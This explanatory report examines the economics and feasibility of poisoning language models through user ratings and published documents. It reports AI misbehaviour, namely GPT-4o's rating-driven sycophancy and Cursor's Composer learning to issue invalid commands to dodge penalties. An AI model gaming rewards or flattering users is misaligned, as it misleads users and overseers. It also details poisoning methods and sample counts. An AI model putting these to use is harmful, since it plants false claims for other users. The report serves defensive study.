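# Who would try to manipulate language models that learn from deployment, and why

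## How deployed language models learn from their users

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on these models, as do coding tools that suggest how to complete a line of code. Developers do most of the training before releasing a model, using web pages, program code and text that they commission. Many then continue training it on data from its users, including the questions they type, the suggestions they accept or ignore, and the ratings they leave.

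Users therefore have some influence over what the model will tell other users, though most never think about it. But a firm that sells vitamins might like an assistant to recommend its brand, and a government might like one to repeat its account of a war. Who has a reason to teach a model something false or self-serving depends on how much effort and money it takes to shift the model, how much they would gain, and whether an easier method would work as well. Judging this requires knowing how one person's click changes the answers another person gets.

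### From a click to a changed model

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training sets and that every user's answers depend on. Even a small model of the kind university researchers use has about seven billion weights. When someone asks a question, the program turns the words into numbers and combines them with the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of the answer. Training adjusts the weights to make some continuations more probable and others less. Developers can keep training a model after release. Learning from deployment means updating a model's weights from data its users produce, either continuously or in batches.

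The useful part of that data consists of feedback signals, which are any user actions that training can treat as a judgment of the model's output. A thumbs up is an obvious signal, but others are easy to give without noticing. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an independent rebuild of the training method behind Cursor, a popular code editor. The rebuild counts pressing the Tab key as accepting the suggestion on the screen and doing nothing for ten seconds as rejecting it.

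Suppose a woman asks a chat assistant which jug filter takes lead out of tap water and clicks the thumbs up on the answer. The company can store her question, the answer and her rating together, and pool that record with other users' records. The next round of training may then include preference tuning, which makes a model more likely to give answers people rated well and less likely to give those they rated badly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes several responses to a prompt, the training system scores each one against a set of "reward signals", and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. User ratings are one reward signal, and others measure whether an answer is correct, safe, and consistent with the company's written rules for the model's behaviour.

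A user's click can affect training in more than one way. A developer may train a reward model to predict which answers people will like, then use it to score new answers that no human sees. Or the developer may train the language model directly on users' ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests two direct methods, one that uses single ratings, up or down, and another that uses pairs of answers with the better one marked. With single ratings, training raises the probability of an answer the user liked, measured against a reference copy of the model that keeps the weights from drifting too far.

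She may have rated the reply highly because it was short and polite, but the update reinforces the whole answer, including the claim that a particular brand removes lead. Because the same weights produce every answer, the update can also change how the model answers similar questions.

Hillel and colleagues planted false claims in small models using only prompts and ratings of the kind any user can send. They dispute the view, which developers have tended to hold, that ratings are low-risk. Developers have held it partly because so many people supply ratings that one odd rating should have little effect.

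### Pages, memories and weights

Someone can manipulate an assistant without changing its weights. For example, an invented company, Brindlewater, might sell a jug filter that does not remove lead and want assistants to say that it does.

Brindlewater can start by putting the claim on web pages. Many assistants use retrieval, which means they fetch web pages or documents while answering, without changing their weights. An assistant that looks up lead filters may find Brindlewater's page and repeat the claim. Marketers call publishing or altering content so that AI assistants mention or recommend something more often generative engine optimization (GEO), and much of it is ordinary advertising work. The claim can appear only in answers for which an assistant fetches that page. It stops appearing when the page is removed, and a reader can often follow the link and see who wrote it.

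A second possibility is assistant memory, the notes an assistant keeps about one user and reuses in later conversations with that user. If Brindlewater got a note into the assistant's memory that a customer trusts its filters, the assistant might lean towards the brand whenever he asked about water, even a year later when he asked about mixing baby formula. But the note would affect only that customer, so Brindlewater would need a separate note for each customer it wanted to influence.

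If the claim got into the weights, it could come up for anyone who asked, whether or not the assistant searched the web, and no link would show where it came from. Taking down a page or clearing a memory would not remove it, so the developer would have to retrain the model or go back to an older version. This reach makes the weights attractive, but Brindlewater cannot write to them directly. It has to get the model to produce the claim, get its ratings past any filters the developer runs and into the training data, and hope that honest customers' ratings do not outweigh its own.

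Developers also crawl the web for training data, so a page can end up in the weights without anyone clicking anything. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a crawling period that runs to May 2026 for a model that went on sale in Europe that September. So a page that Brindlewater wrote to show up in this year's searches could be used to train next year's model. Poisoning, which means deliberately supplying training data to change what a model learns, can therefore happen through published text as well as through use. An attacker's calculations differ a good deal between the two routes, and only the route through use depends on which products actually learn from their users.

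### Which products learn from use

Cursor offers the clearest case of continuous updating. Its Tab feature guesses the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The company wanted Tab to stay silent when a suggestion would probably annoy, so it attached a number, the reward, to each outcome. In Jain's simplified version an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

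0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* is above one in four. A model that training has pushed towards higher reward will therefore speak up only when it has at least that chance of being right. Cursor's real formula is more complicated, with allowances for the size of the suggestion among other things.

To turn rewards into new weights, Cursor uses a standard result, the policy gradient theorem:

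∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, *s* is the state of the programmer's code, *a* is the suggestion, π is the probability that the model makes that suggestion in that state, and R is the reward. J is the average reward that training tries to raise, and E is an average over all the suggestions shown. For each suggestion, training finds the change to the weights that would make it more likely and multiplies that change by the reward. It then averages the results and moves the weights a step in that direction. A rejection has a negative reward, so it pushes the weights toward making that suggestion less likely.

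The formula holds only if the suggestions came from the model being trained, so after each step the old data goes stale and Cursor has to release the new version to users. When Jain wrote, a full cycle took between one and a half and two hours. At the average rate of traffic, that is about 25 to 33 million requests per cycle, though Tab shows a suggestion for only some of them. A handful of false verdicts on everyday code would barely affect an average that size. The same handful might be most of the evidence about a software library that few programmers use, so dilution probably protects common subjects better than rare ones.

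By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns them into rewards, updates all the model's weights and tests the result. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a trial against the earlier version, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

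Those gains are modest. Jackson and colleagues call the signal noisy and say it takes large batches to make progress, so a lone manipulator would probably have little effect. But the training loop also went wrong without any manipulation. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model was never penalized for them, and it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably have failed. Cursor found the problem and began counting those sessions as failures. A flaw in how a company collects its data can evidently change a model's behavior to some extent before anyone notices.

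SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company formerly known as xAI, has since bought Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated in August to cover Grok 4.6, states that the company tuned the newer model on anonymized workflow data from Cursor, so what programmers do in an editor now helps shape a general chat assistant.

The same summary confirms that SpaceXAI trains on users' conversations with Grok, subject to opt-outs, and describes the model as "continuously refined on new data". How often this happens is less clear. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X, the company credited X's millions of users with helping it to see quickly where training needed improvement, in a statement carried by CBS News. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* reports weekly upgrades based on real-world use, but it is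 a post on a retailer's blog and therefore weak evidence. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) mentions training on "human and synthetic reward signals", but the human signals could as easily come from paid raters as from customers. Grok does learn from its users, but the evidence does not show that it is updated at anything close to Cursor's hourly rate.

The other large chat assistants seem to be retrained periodically, with user data stored until the developer prepares a new release. The EU's AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, and the official template, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, requires them to disclose any use of data from people's interactions with their products. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI answered "No" on interactions with the model itself and "Yes" on interactions with its other products. It presumably answered "No" because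 Astra had no public users during training. OpenAI adds that it may use what individuals type into ChatGPT and into Codex, its coding tool, unless they opt out. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists user data and user interactions with the model as training data, subject to the company's terms and users' settings.

According to Anthropic's *Model Training Notice*, the company trains on chats from users who have opted in, chats that its systems flag for breaking the usage policy, and chats that users submit as feedback. Someone who has never opted in can therefore still add a conversation to the training data by sending feedback on it. Feedback is the part of that data that an outsider, including a manipulator, can add to at will.

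All this is thin evidence about how much weight any company gives to a rating. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, maintains a tracker called *GPAI Training Transparency*, which counts 80 published summaries and 46 models that should have one but apparently do not. It lists nothing from the Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the group also complained about wording such as "may use", which leaves unclear whether a company did something.

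The two schedules would suit different manipulators. Under continuous updating, manipulators could see within hours whether a campaign had worked and try again, but honest users would start correcting the damage just as quickly. Under periodic retraining, manipulators might wait months without knowing whether their ratings had passed the filters. If the ratings had passed, the change would probably last until the next release.

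### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings can change a widely used model's behavior even when nobody is coordinating them, and the best record of this comes from OpenAI. GPT-4o was a main model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The company began rolling out another on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, and OpenAI admitted that it not only flattered users but also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

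Among other changes, the update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs up and thumbs down and altered how OpenAI handled memory and fresher data. OpenAI said that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI described its assessment as early and said only that each change may have played a part, so it is fair to say that the ratings contributed, but too strong to say that they caused the sycophancy alone.

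OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and so did a trial on a small group of users. The trial may have looked good partly because such trials rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn thumbs up. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that something was wrong. It edited the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

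Nobody was trying to make GPT-4o flatter its users. Many people independently favored flattering responses, and a manipulator with a few hundred accounts cannot count on that kind of agreement. A narrower manipulation could be harder to detect, however. Users could encounter GPT-4o's flattery in almost any conversation, and OpenAI still needed two days of live use to be sure of the problem. A false claim about one brand of water filter would appear only when somebody asked about water filters, and a general test of the model's manners would be unlikely to include such questions.

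## Why email spam paid, and the same sum for language models

A manipulator who could get a narrow false claim past a developer's tests would still need a motive, and for many it would be money. Email spam is probably the best-documented case of people earning money by abusing a shared system. Sending a message cost so little that spam was profitable even though nearly everyone ignored it and few people admit to buying from it.

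*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spammers and the merchants they advertised collected only about $200 million a year worldwide, while American firms and consumers bore costs of almost $20 billion. Spammers did not pay those costs, so the costs gave them no reason to stop. The harm an activity does is therefore a poor predictor of who will do it, and a forecast of who would manipulate language models has to start with what manipulators would earn and spend.

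### Twenty-eight sales

Advertisers who use paper mail multiply the conversion rate (the share of recipients who buy) by the profit on each sale, and a mailing pays if the result exceeds the cost of reaching one person. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) cites an average response rate of 2.15% for paper mail and a cost of $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters. At the lowest cost, a million letters would cost $250,000 and bring 21,500 replies, or about $12 per reply. Nobody outside the trade could do this sum for spam, because spammers do not publish accounts.

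Kanich and colleagues measured the conversion rate from inside Storm, a botnet, or network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Storm's operators issued orders from a few master servers. Some infected machines, called proxies, passed the orders to others, called workers, which sent the email. Each order held a message template, a list of addresses and a list of web links to insert. The researchers deliberately infected eight of their own machines, which Storm then used as proxies. As orders passed through these machines, the researchers replaced the links with ones to websites they had built.

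The spam would have gone out anyway, but people who clicked on it now reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. The copy of Storm's pharmacy had a working shopping basket but showed an error message at checkout. Kanich and colleagues counted each attempt to check out as a sale, though they could not know whether the customer would have completed the purchase. They excluded visits by automated programs, which made most of the requests to their sites.

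They followed nearly 470 million messages from three campaigns in March and April 2008. Two campaigns tried to infect more computers by passing off Storm's own software as a program for viewing electronic postcards. The third advertised the pharmacy, and over 26 days the workers were instructed to send it to 347.6 million addresses. About 82.7 million of those messages reached a mail server. The pharmacy site then had 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, 27 of them for male-enhancement products. That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million addresses targeted.

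The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues assumed that the pharmacy would split this equally with the spammer, who would get about $3.93. Hired delivery cost a little under $80 per million messages at the time. At that price, delivery would have cost nearly $1,000 for each sale of about $100. The researchers concluded that hired delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper to be worth buying.

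Twenty-eight sales is a small sample, and chance could easily have made the count 20 or 40. But even 40 would have brought in only about $11 per million messages before the pharmacy took its half. Other campaigns may have done far better, and Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their rates elsewhere. They mention a 2003 newspaper investigation that credited one spammer with 0.00036 sales per message, more than 4,000 times Storm's rate.

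Yet Storm kept advertising the pharmacy. Kanich and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam for themselves. Those messages went to almost exactly the same mix of email providers as the messages that spread Storm, which only the botnet's owners would have sent. As owners, they would not have had to pay the market price for delivery. Their main cost would have been wages, which the researchers guessed were those of two or three good programmers.

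The researchers estimated that their proxies handled about 1.5% of Storm, so the whole botnet's pharmacy spam would have brought in about $7,000 a day, or up to $3.5 million a year if every day matched its active days, with half going to the senders. The postcard campaigns could also have added between 3,500 and 8,500 machines a day to the botnet. Someone who already owned the means of sending spam could therefore profit from it, while someone who had to hire them could lose money.

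The same would probably hold for language models. A gang that controls thousands of accounts for other purposes would spend little extra to have them rate an assistant's answers. Brindlewater, the invented seller of water filters, would start with nothing and pay the market price for everything.

### Senders, sellers and suppliers

In 2008 Kanich and colleagues suspected that spam could pay only for a team that could do every job itself. Later research found that many specialists shared the work. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced one Viagra advertisement that a botnet called Grum sent in October 2010. The web address in its link came from a Russian registrar. A machine in China directed browsers to a server in Brazil, which displayed a shop called Pharmacy Express. The payment page ran on a machine in Turkey, and a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money.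 Ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

The spammers in this chain worked as advertisers. The people behind a shop ran an affiliate program, in which they supplied the website, payment service and goods, and paid outsiders a commission on each sale they brought in. Levchenko and colleagues put the usual commission at 30 to 50%.

*PharmaLeaks*, by McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, studies this business through leaked records of more than $185 million in sales. The owners of rival Russian pharmacy programs, or people on their side, had broken into each other's systems and leaked the records. Records leaked by a rival could be false, but the researchers found in them every order they had placed with the same programs during earlier work, with the correct details.

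In 2008 two sister programs, GlavMed and SpamIt, together took in $60.1 million. About 38 cents of each dollar went to affiliates, 20 to suppliers for pills and shipping, 10 to payment processors and 3 back to customers as refunds. Overheads such as servers came out of the rest, and McCoy and colleagues thought a successful program's owners typically kept 10 to 20% of revenue. Repeat orders made up 38% of SpamIt's average revenue, so many customers evidently got something they wanted. A sender's first sale could therefore lead to later ones, which Kanich and colleagues could not measure.

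Most affiliates earned little, and the top tenth brought in 75 to 90% of each program's revenue. Even at SpamIt, which admitted spammers by invitation only, the median affiliate earned $3,320 a year. The five most successful affiliates across the programs each made more than $1 million in twelve months. Storm's operator received only $169,000 for advertising SpamIt's shops directly, far less than Kanich and colleagues' extrapolation would suggest, though the operator may also have worked for other programs or rented out the botnet.

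*The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, reports that criminal organizations often paid a fee to use botnets such as Cutwail. According to Gizmodo Australia, Cutwail's operators usually charged $100 to $500 per million messages but offered 100 million messages a day for $10,000 a month, or about $3.33 per million. A sender with Storm's sales rate would have earned $3.93 per million on a 50% commission and $3.14 on a 40% commission. These figures come from different botnets and different years, so they show little more than that a customer's margin would have been thin even at the best price.

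Botnet operators paid suppliers of their own. Gizmodo's *Inside the Big Business of Spam Botnets* describes groups that installed botnet software on thousands of computers for a fee, and flyingpenguin's *The Underground Spam Economy* quotes the researchers' estimate that Cutwail's operators may have made recurring payments of $1,500 to $15,000 to maintain and enlarge their network. Spammers could also buy accounts. Online services limit how much each account or internet address can do, and Google's Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, considers those limits a major reason for the lively black market in accounts and addresses.

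A manipulator of language models could buy accounts from the same market, since every account can rate answers. The affiliate arrangement would also work here, because Brindlewater could offer a commission to someone who understands training without knowing anything about it itself. McCoy and colleagues point out that commissions let the pharmacies leave experiments to hundreds of advertisers and pay only for the ones that worked. With the same arrangement, many people might try to manipulate a model and lose money before anyone found out whether it could be profitable.

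### Spammers who trained the filter

Spam filters blocked most of Storm's pharmacy messages, and some filters learn from their users. Gmail's filter relies on classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, here spam and legitimate mail. When users report that a message in the spam folder is not spam, Google can use the report as training data.

Spammers used that button as well. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced groups regularly tried to throw the Gmail filter off by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He calls the technique model skewing, which is poisoning that shifts a classifier's boundary between acceptable and abusive content. He also describes people filing false reports to get a competitor's content penalized.

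These attempts are the clearest precedent for organized poisoning of a system that learns from its users. The people behind them had a commercial motive and sent feedback through the same channel as other users. Bursztein does not say how many accounts they used, what they spent, or whether they changed the filter's behavior. He could count only the attempts that Google noticed, so his count might miss a more careful group. Four attempts in a few months suggest that somebody thought the effort worthwhile, perhaps because it cost very little.

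The Storm figures help explain why they might have thought so. In 2008 Gmail let about 7 in every 100,000 of Storm's pharmacy messages into the inboxes of the researchers' test accounts. If a change in the filter had let through another 7 in every 100,000, twice as many Gmail users would have seen the advertisement without the spammers sending any more messages. The test was small and brief, and Google's filter had surely changed by 2017, but with any filter that stops nearly all spam, a small increase in the share it lets through could double a spammer's sales.

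Nelson, Barreno and other academic researchers had tried something similar much earlier. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, they attacked a popular filter called SpamBayes, assuming that an organization retrained it regularly, perhaps weekly, on its users' mail. By controlling 1% of the training messages, they made it so unreliable that most users would gain nothing by keeping it. They suggested that a spammer might want to ruin the filter so that its owner would switch it off and see the advertisements, or that a contractor might want to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. They used at most 10,000 training messages, so their result is weak evidence about a service the size of Gmail. The two motives are still useful to distinguish, because the spammer's success would help every other spammer, while the contractor's would help only the contractor.

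### The break-even condition

The advertisers' test can be adapted to a language model. A campaign to manipulate a model earns more than it costs if

N·Δ·a·m·s·L > C + u·L + F

The left side is what the attacker earns and the right side is what the campaign costs. The table defines each term and gives an invented value for Brindlewater, which wants a chat assistant to recommend its jug filter to people worried about lead.

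| Term | Meaning | Brindlewater |
|---|---|---|
| N | relevant questions that users ask per day | 20,000 |
| Δ | rise in the share of answers that the attacker wants | 0.02 |
| a | chance that such an answer leads to the profitable act | 0.01 |
| m | profit per act | $40 |
| s | share of that profit the attacker keeps | 1 |
| L | days the effect lasts | 60 |
| C | set-up cost | $5,000 |
| u | upkeep per day | $50 |
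| F | expected penalties | $1,000 |

Δ measures only the change. If the assistant already recommended Brindlewater in 3% of its answers about lead and the campaign raised this to 5%, Δ would be 0.02. Depending on the attacker, the profitable act could be a purchase, a download or, for the spammers who used to promote cheap shares they already owned, a trade that raises the price. The chance *a* varies widely with what the attacker asks for. According to CCIED's *Spamalytics*, the Storm project's summary, one in ten visitors to the fake postcard sites downloaded and ran the program, but only about one in 376 visits to the pharmacy reached the checkout. F is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what that would cost, so a 5% chance of losing $20,000 comes to $1,000.

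With these numbers, the campaign produces 400 extra recommendations a day, which lead to four extra sales and $160 in profit. Over 60 days, Brindlewater earns $9,600. It spends $5,000 on set-up and $3,000 on upkeep and expects to lose $1,000 in penalties, a total of $9,000, so it expects a net gain of $600.

Small changes would wipe out the gain. Rearranging the condition gives the number of days the effect must last:

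L > (C + F) / (N·Δ·a·m·s − u)

Brindlewater would break even in about 55 days ($6,000 divided by $110). If the developer released a clean model after 30 days, the company would lose $2,700. An affiliate on a 40% commission with the same expenses would clear only $14 a day after upkeep and would need the effect to last well over a year. If the same answers sold whole-house systems at a profit of $400 each, the campaign would pay for itself in four days. Expensive products and services are therefore more likely targets than cheap ones, at least where buyers would trust an assistant's advice about them.

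Meeting the condition is also not enough to make manipulation sensible. Brindlewater would make a profit of $600 on spending of about $8,000, and would risk public disgrace. If GEO or ordinary advertising brought in more for the same money, it would have no commercial reason to try to influence the weights.

### Where language models differ from spam

Storm fits the same condition. Every message carried the advertisement, so Δ was 1, and *a* was one in 12.4 million. Storm's operators could choose N, so they made up for the low *a* by sending more messages. Brindlewater cannot choose N, which depends on how many people ask about lead in tap water, so it has to earn its money from a fixed number of questions. It might look for a more popular subject, but honest ratings there would dilute its own and probably make Δ harder to raise.

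The manipulator has a better chance with each person reached, however. A spammer has to get past a filter, and even then the reader can ignore a stranger's advertisement. An assistant makes the recommendation itself, to someone who has just asked for one. That ought to make *a* far larger than one in 12.4 million.

The pharmacy records partly support this. The highest-earning affiliate that McCoy and colleagues found made $4.6 million by advertising on the web, without relying on email. GlavMed's affiliates, who mostly worked by manipulating search results, also sold a wider range of drugs than SpamIt's spammers, presumably because they could reach people who were already looking for a particular treatment. But the median GlavMed affiliate earned only $292 a year, so reaching these people did not guarantee an income. GlavMed also let almost anyone join, which may partly explain the low median.

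The calculation depends on how much larger *a* would be for an assistant, which is uncertain. Brindlewater's one in 100 is a guess. If the true figure were one in 10,000, the campaign would bring in $1.60 a day, less than its upkeep.

A second difference is who benefits. When one group of spammers weakens Gmail's filter, other spammers with similar messages get through as well. A group that sends a twentieth of those messages gets about a twentieth of the extra deliveries, however much it paid to cause them. Its *s* in the break-even condition is therefore small, which makes the attempts on Gmail more surprising and suggests that they were cheap or that the groups behind them were large. A planted brand name would help one company, so Brindlewater would keep all the extra profit and could justify spending more.

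However, planting a brand name would also give competitors a reason to act against it. No spammer has a reason to repair a spam filter that a competitor has weakened, but other makers of water filters would lose sales whenever an assistant recommended Brindlewater. They could complain to the developer or try to get their own names into the answers. If several firms planted their names, each would gain less than it had planned, and the effect might not last long enough to pay for the set-up.

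Spammers also learn quickly whether something has worked. Most people who visited the fake pharmacy did so within a day of Storm sending the message. Dark Reading reports that Cutwail's operators tracked the performance of each infected machine and reworked messages until filters no longer caught them. Cutwail sent 87.7 billion messages in under four weeks in the summer of 2010, so its operators could test many versions and discard most of them.

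A manipulator could work at roughly that pace only on a continuously updated product such as Cursor, where honest users might soon undo the effect. If Brindlewater's claim lasted five days there, the company would earn $550 after upkeep, so the campaign would be profitable only if set-up and expected penalties together cost less than that. Manipulators would therefore have to make cheap, frequent attempts, as spammers did.

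With periodic retraining, the company might wait months to learn whether an attempt had worked, and each attempt would be riskier. A claim that lasted the three months between releases would earn about $9,900 after upkeep. That would cover the expected penalties and one $5,000 attempt but not a second, so the company could expect a profit only if it thought each attempt had a better than 56% chance of working.

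## What it costs to change a model's weights through ordinary use

Brindlewater's $5,000 set-up cost was a guess. To improve on it, the company would need to know how many poisoned ratings it takes to change a model's answers and what each rating costs. Researchers have measured the number in small models, and the prices of fake accounts give a rough idea of the cost per rating.

### Two hundred ratings

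Hillel and colleagues came closest to testing Brindlewater's problem. They worked mainly with Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with seven billion weights that anyone can download, and checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B, which is the same size. Their attacker could choose the prompts and the ratings but could not write the replies.

A rating can only reinforce something the model has already said. If the model never makes the false claim, the attacker has nothing to reward, and if it always does, rewarding it has little effect. Hillel and colleagues therefore worded their prompts so that the model gave the false answer about half the time, and rewarded it when it did. They also tried the prompts on GPT-5, a much larger commercial model, which gave the planted answer in 43% of 150 attempts. They did not train GPT-5 on the results.

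For training, the researchers mixed the poisoned ratings with ordinary ones from a public collection, usually 200 poisoned examples in a set of 2,000. They then asked the retrained model about the subject without the attacker's prompts. Some questions had the model choose between two statements, and others had it write its own answer, which GPT-4o judged. The researchers checked a sample of GPT-4o's judgments by hand and agreed with every judgment in the sample.

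One planted claim was that an invented animal existed. The model chose it in 5% of multiple-choice trials before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. With false financial news, such as a report of a sudden fall in a share index, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. In a third test, the researchers rewarded program code that leaves out a check on whether a website is genuine. The model then chose the insecure code in 53% of multiple-choice trials and wrote it in 60% of its own answers. Its scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only that kind of score would have missed these changes.

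Hillel and colleagues argue that the 34% starting rate for financial news makes their result conservative, because the attack had to work against a model that was already unreliable. But a model that accepts a false headline a third of the time may also be easier to push further, and a better-informed one might resist the attack.

They then tested whether a large number of honest ratings would counteract the attack. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the weights in one direction, while ordinary ratings push in unrelated directions and cancel little of the effect. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that honest ratings protect a model simply by outnumbering poisoned ones. However, the ordinary ratings came from a general collection and mostly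 had nothing to do with share prices, so the experiment does not show what would happen if thousands of honest users were also rating answers about lead filters.

### Answers a model already gives

Most of those figures come from multiple-choice questions, which make the attack look more effective than it is. Someone who asks an assistant which filter to buy gets a written answer, and the model isn't limited to a fixed set of options.

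When Hillel and colleagues let the model write its own answers, the invented animal and the false news mostly disappeared, and the model went back to what it would have said before. This happened with sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10 to 40% of them poisoned. Even 2,000 poisoned ratings out of 5,000 were not enough. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, the planted claim appeared in 16% of answers. It seems very unlikely that half of a commercial developer's feedback would be poisoned.

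Insecure code was much easier to induce, and 200 poisoned ratings produced it in 60% of answers. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model could already write code with or without the check, so training only had to make it omit the check more often. To describe the animal, the model had to produce something new and stop correctly answering that no such animal exists.

Planting the new claim therefore took 25 times as many ratings and had about a quarter of the effect. The two subjects differ in other ways too, so the ratio may not hold in general, but strengthening something already in a model's output is evidently much easier than adding something new. An unknown company like Brindlewater would be like the invented animal. A large manufacturer that assistants already mention alongside its rivals would be closer to the insecure code, and would presumably find manipulation easier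 than an unknown company would, but have less need of it.

How hard it is to change a model's weights also depends on how the developer trains. The results above come from training on single ratings. Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal test with their other method, which trains on pairs of answers. They report 11% for multiple-choice questions, though they don't make clear whether this is a rate or an increase, and 5% for written answers. They call these effects comparable to the earlier ones, but 11% is far below 51%.

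Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, offer a possible explanation. They were studying people who supply developers with poisoned training sets, so their attacker could write the answers as well as rank them. In one test they poisoned 10% of the pairs in order to make two small models speak badly of artificial intelligence whenever the subject came up. For each pair they calculated

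m(x) = log p(preferred answer | x) − log p(rejected answer | x),

where *x* is the prompt and *p* is the probability that the model gives that answer. If m(x) is positive, the model is more likely to write the attacker's answer than the alternative. Before training, this was true of 6.5% of the poisoned pairs for one model and 1.3% for the other. After training, it was true of 98.7% and 99.6%.

When Wu and colleagues gave the models new prompts about AI and let them write, only 30% of one model's answers and 7% of the other's were negative, up from 1% each. Measured by m(x), the attack had worked almost perfectly. But m(x) compares only two of the enormous number of answers a model can give, so training can make the poisoned answer ten times as likely as its rival while the model keeps writing one of the others.

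The gap between 30% and 7% may be partly due to chance, because Wu and colleagues ran each test only once. They had far more success with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. With that method, the planted behavior appeared in 82 to 100% of cases at poisoning rates of 2 to 10%. So an attacker would do much better if a developer trained the model to copy well-rated conversations than if it used the ratings only to compare answers. Companies rarely say which method they use.

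### Documents in place of ratings

A manipulator could also publish documents and wait for developers to collect them. For years researchers assumed that a successful attack would require a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, so attacks would become harder as models grew and trained on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the team trained the larger ones on proportionally more text. They added to each training set 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model output gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its input.

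A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. They used poisoned examples to teach a model to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase was present. When they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked. This held for both Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune. Learning from deployment resembles fine-tuning more than it does training from scratch, so the result supports what Hillel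 and colleagues saw with 10,000 clean ratings.

But a trigger phrase makes the attacker's job easier, because almost nobody else uses it and so nothing else in the training data teaches the model a different response to it. That suits an attacker who plans to type the phrase himself, such as a jailbreaker. Brindlewater, however, needs its claim to appear when strangers ask ordinary questions about tap water, which the training data already covers extensively. For a commercial claim, 250 documents is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate.

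Souly and colleagues acknowledge that more complex behaviors might need more documents. They also kept training some poisoned models on clean data. A trigger made these models switch from English to German, and this effect slowly faded, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poison. Regular retraining on honest data might weaken a planted claim in the same way, which would shorten L, the number of days the effect lasts in the break-even condition.

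Larger models may be easier to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were harmful. The larger models generally picked up the harmful behavior faster, although one series, Google's Gemma 2, seemed to show the opposite. If the trend continues, poisoning a commercial model could take fewer than the 200 ratings that worked on a model with seven billion weights. But better models might have firmer knowledge, which would make false claims harder to instill, and neither experiment measured that.

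### What survives later training

A claim that a model learns from a web page has to survive the later stages of training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token text dataset, trained models with up to seven billion weights on it, and then fine-tuned them into chat assistants, with preference tuning as the last step.

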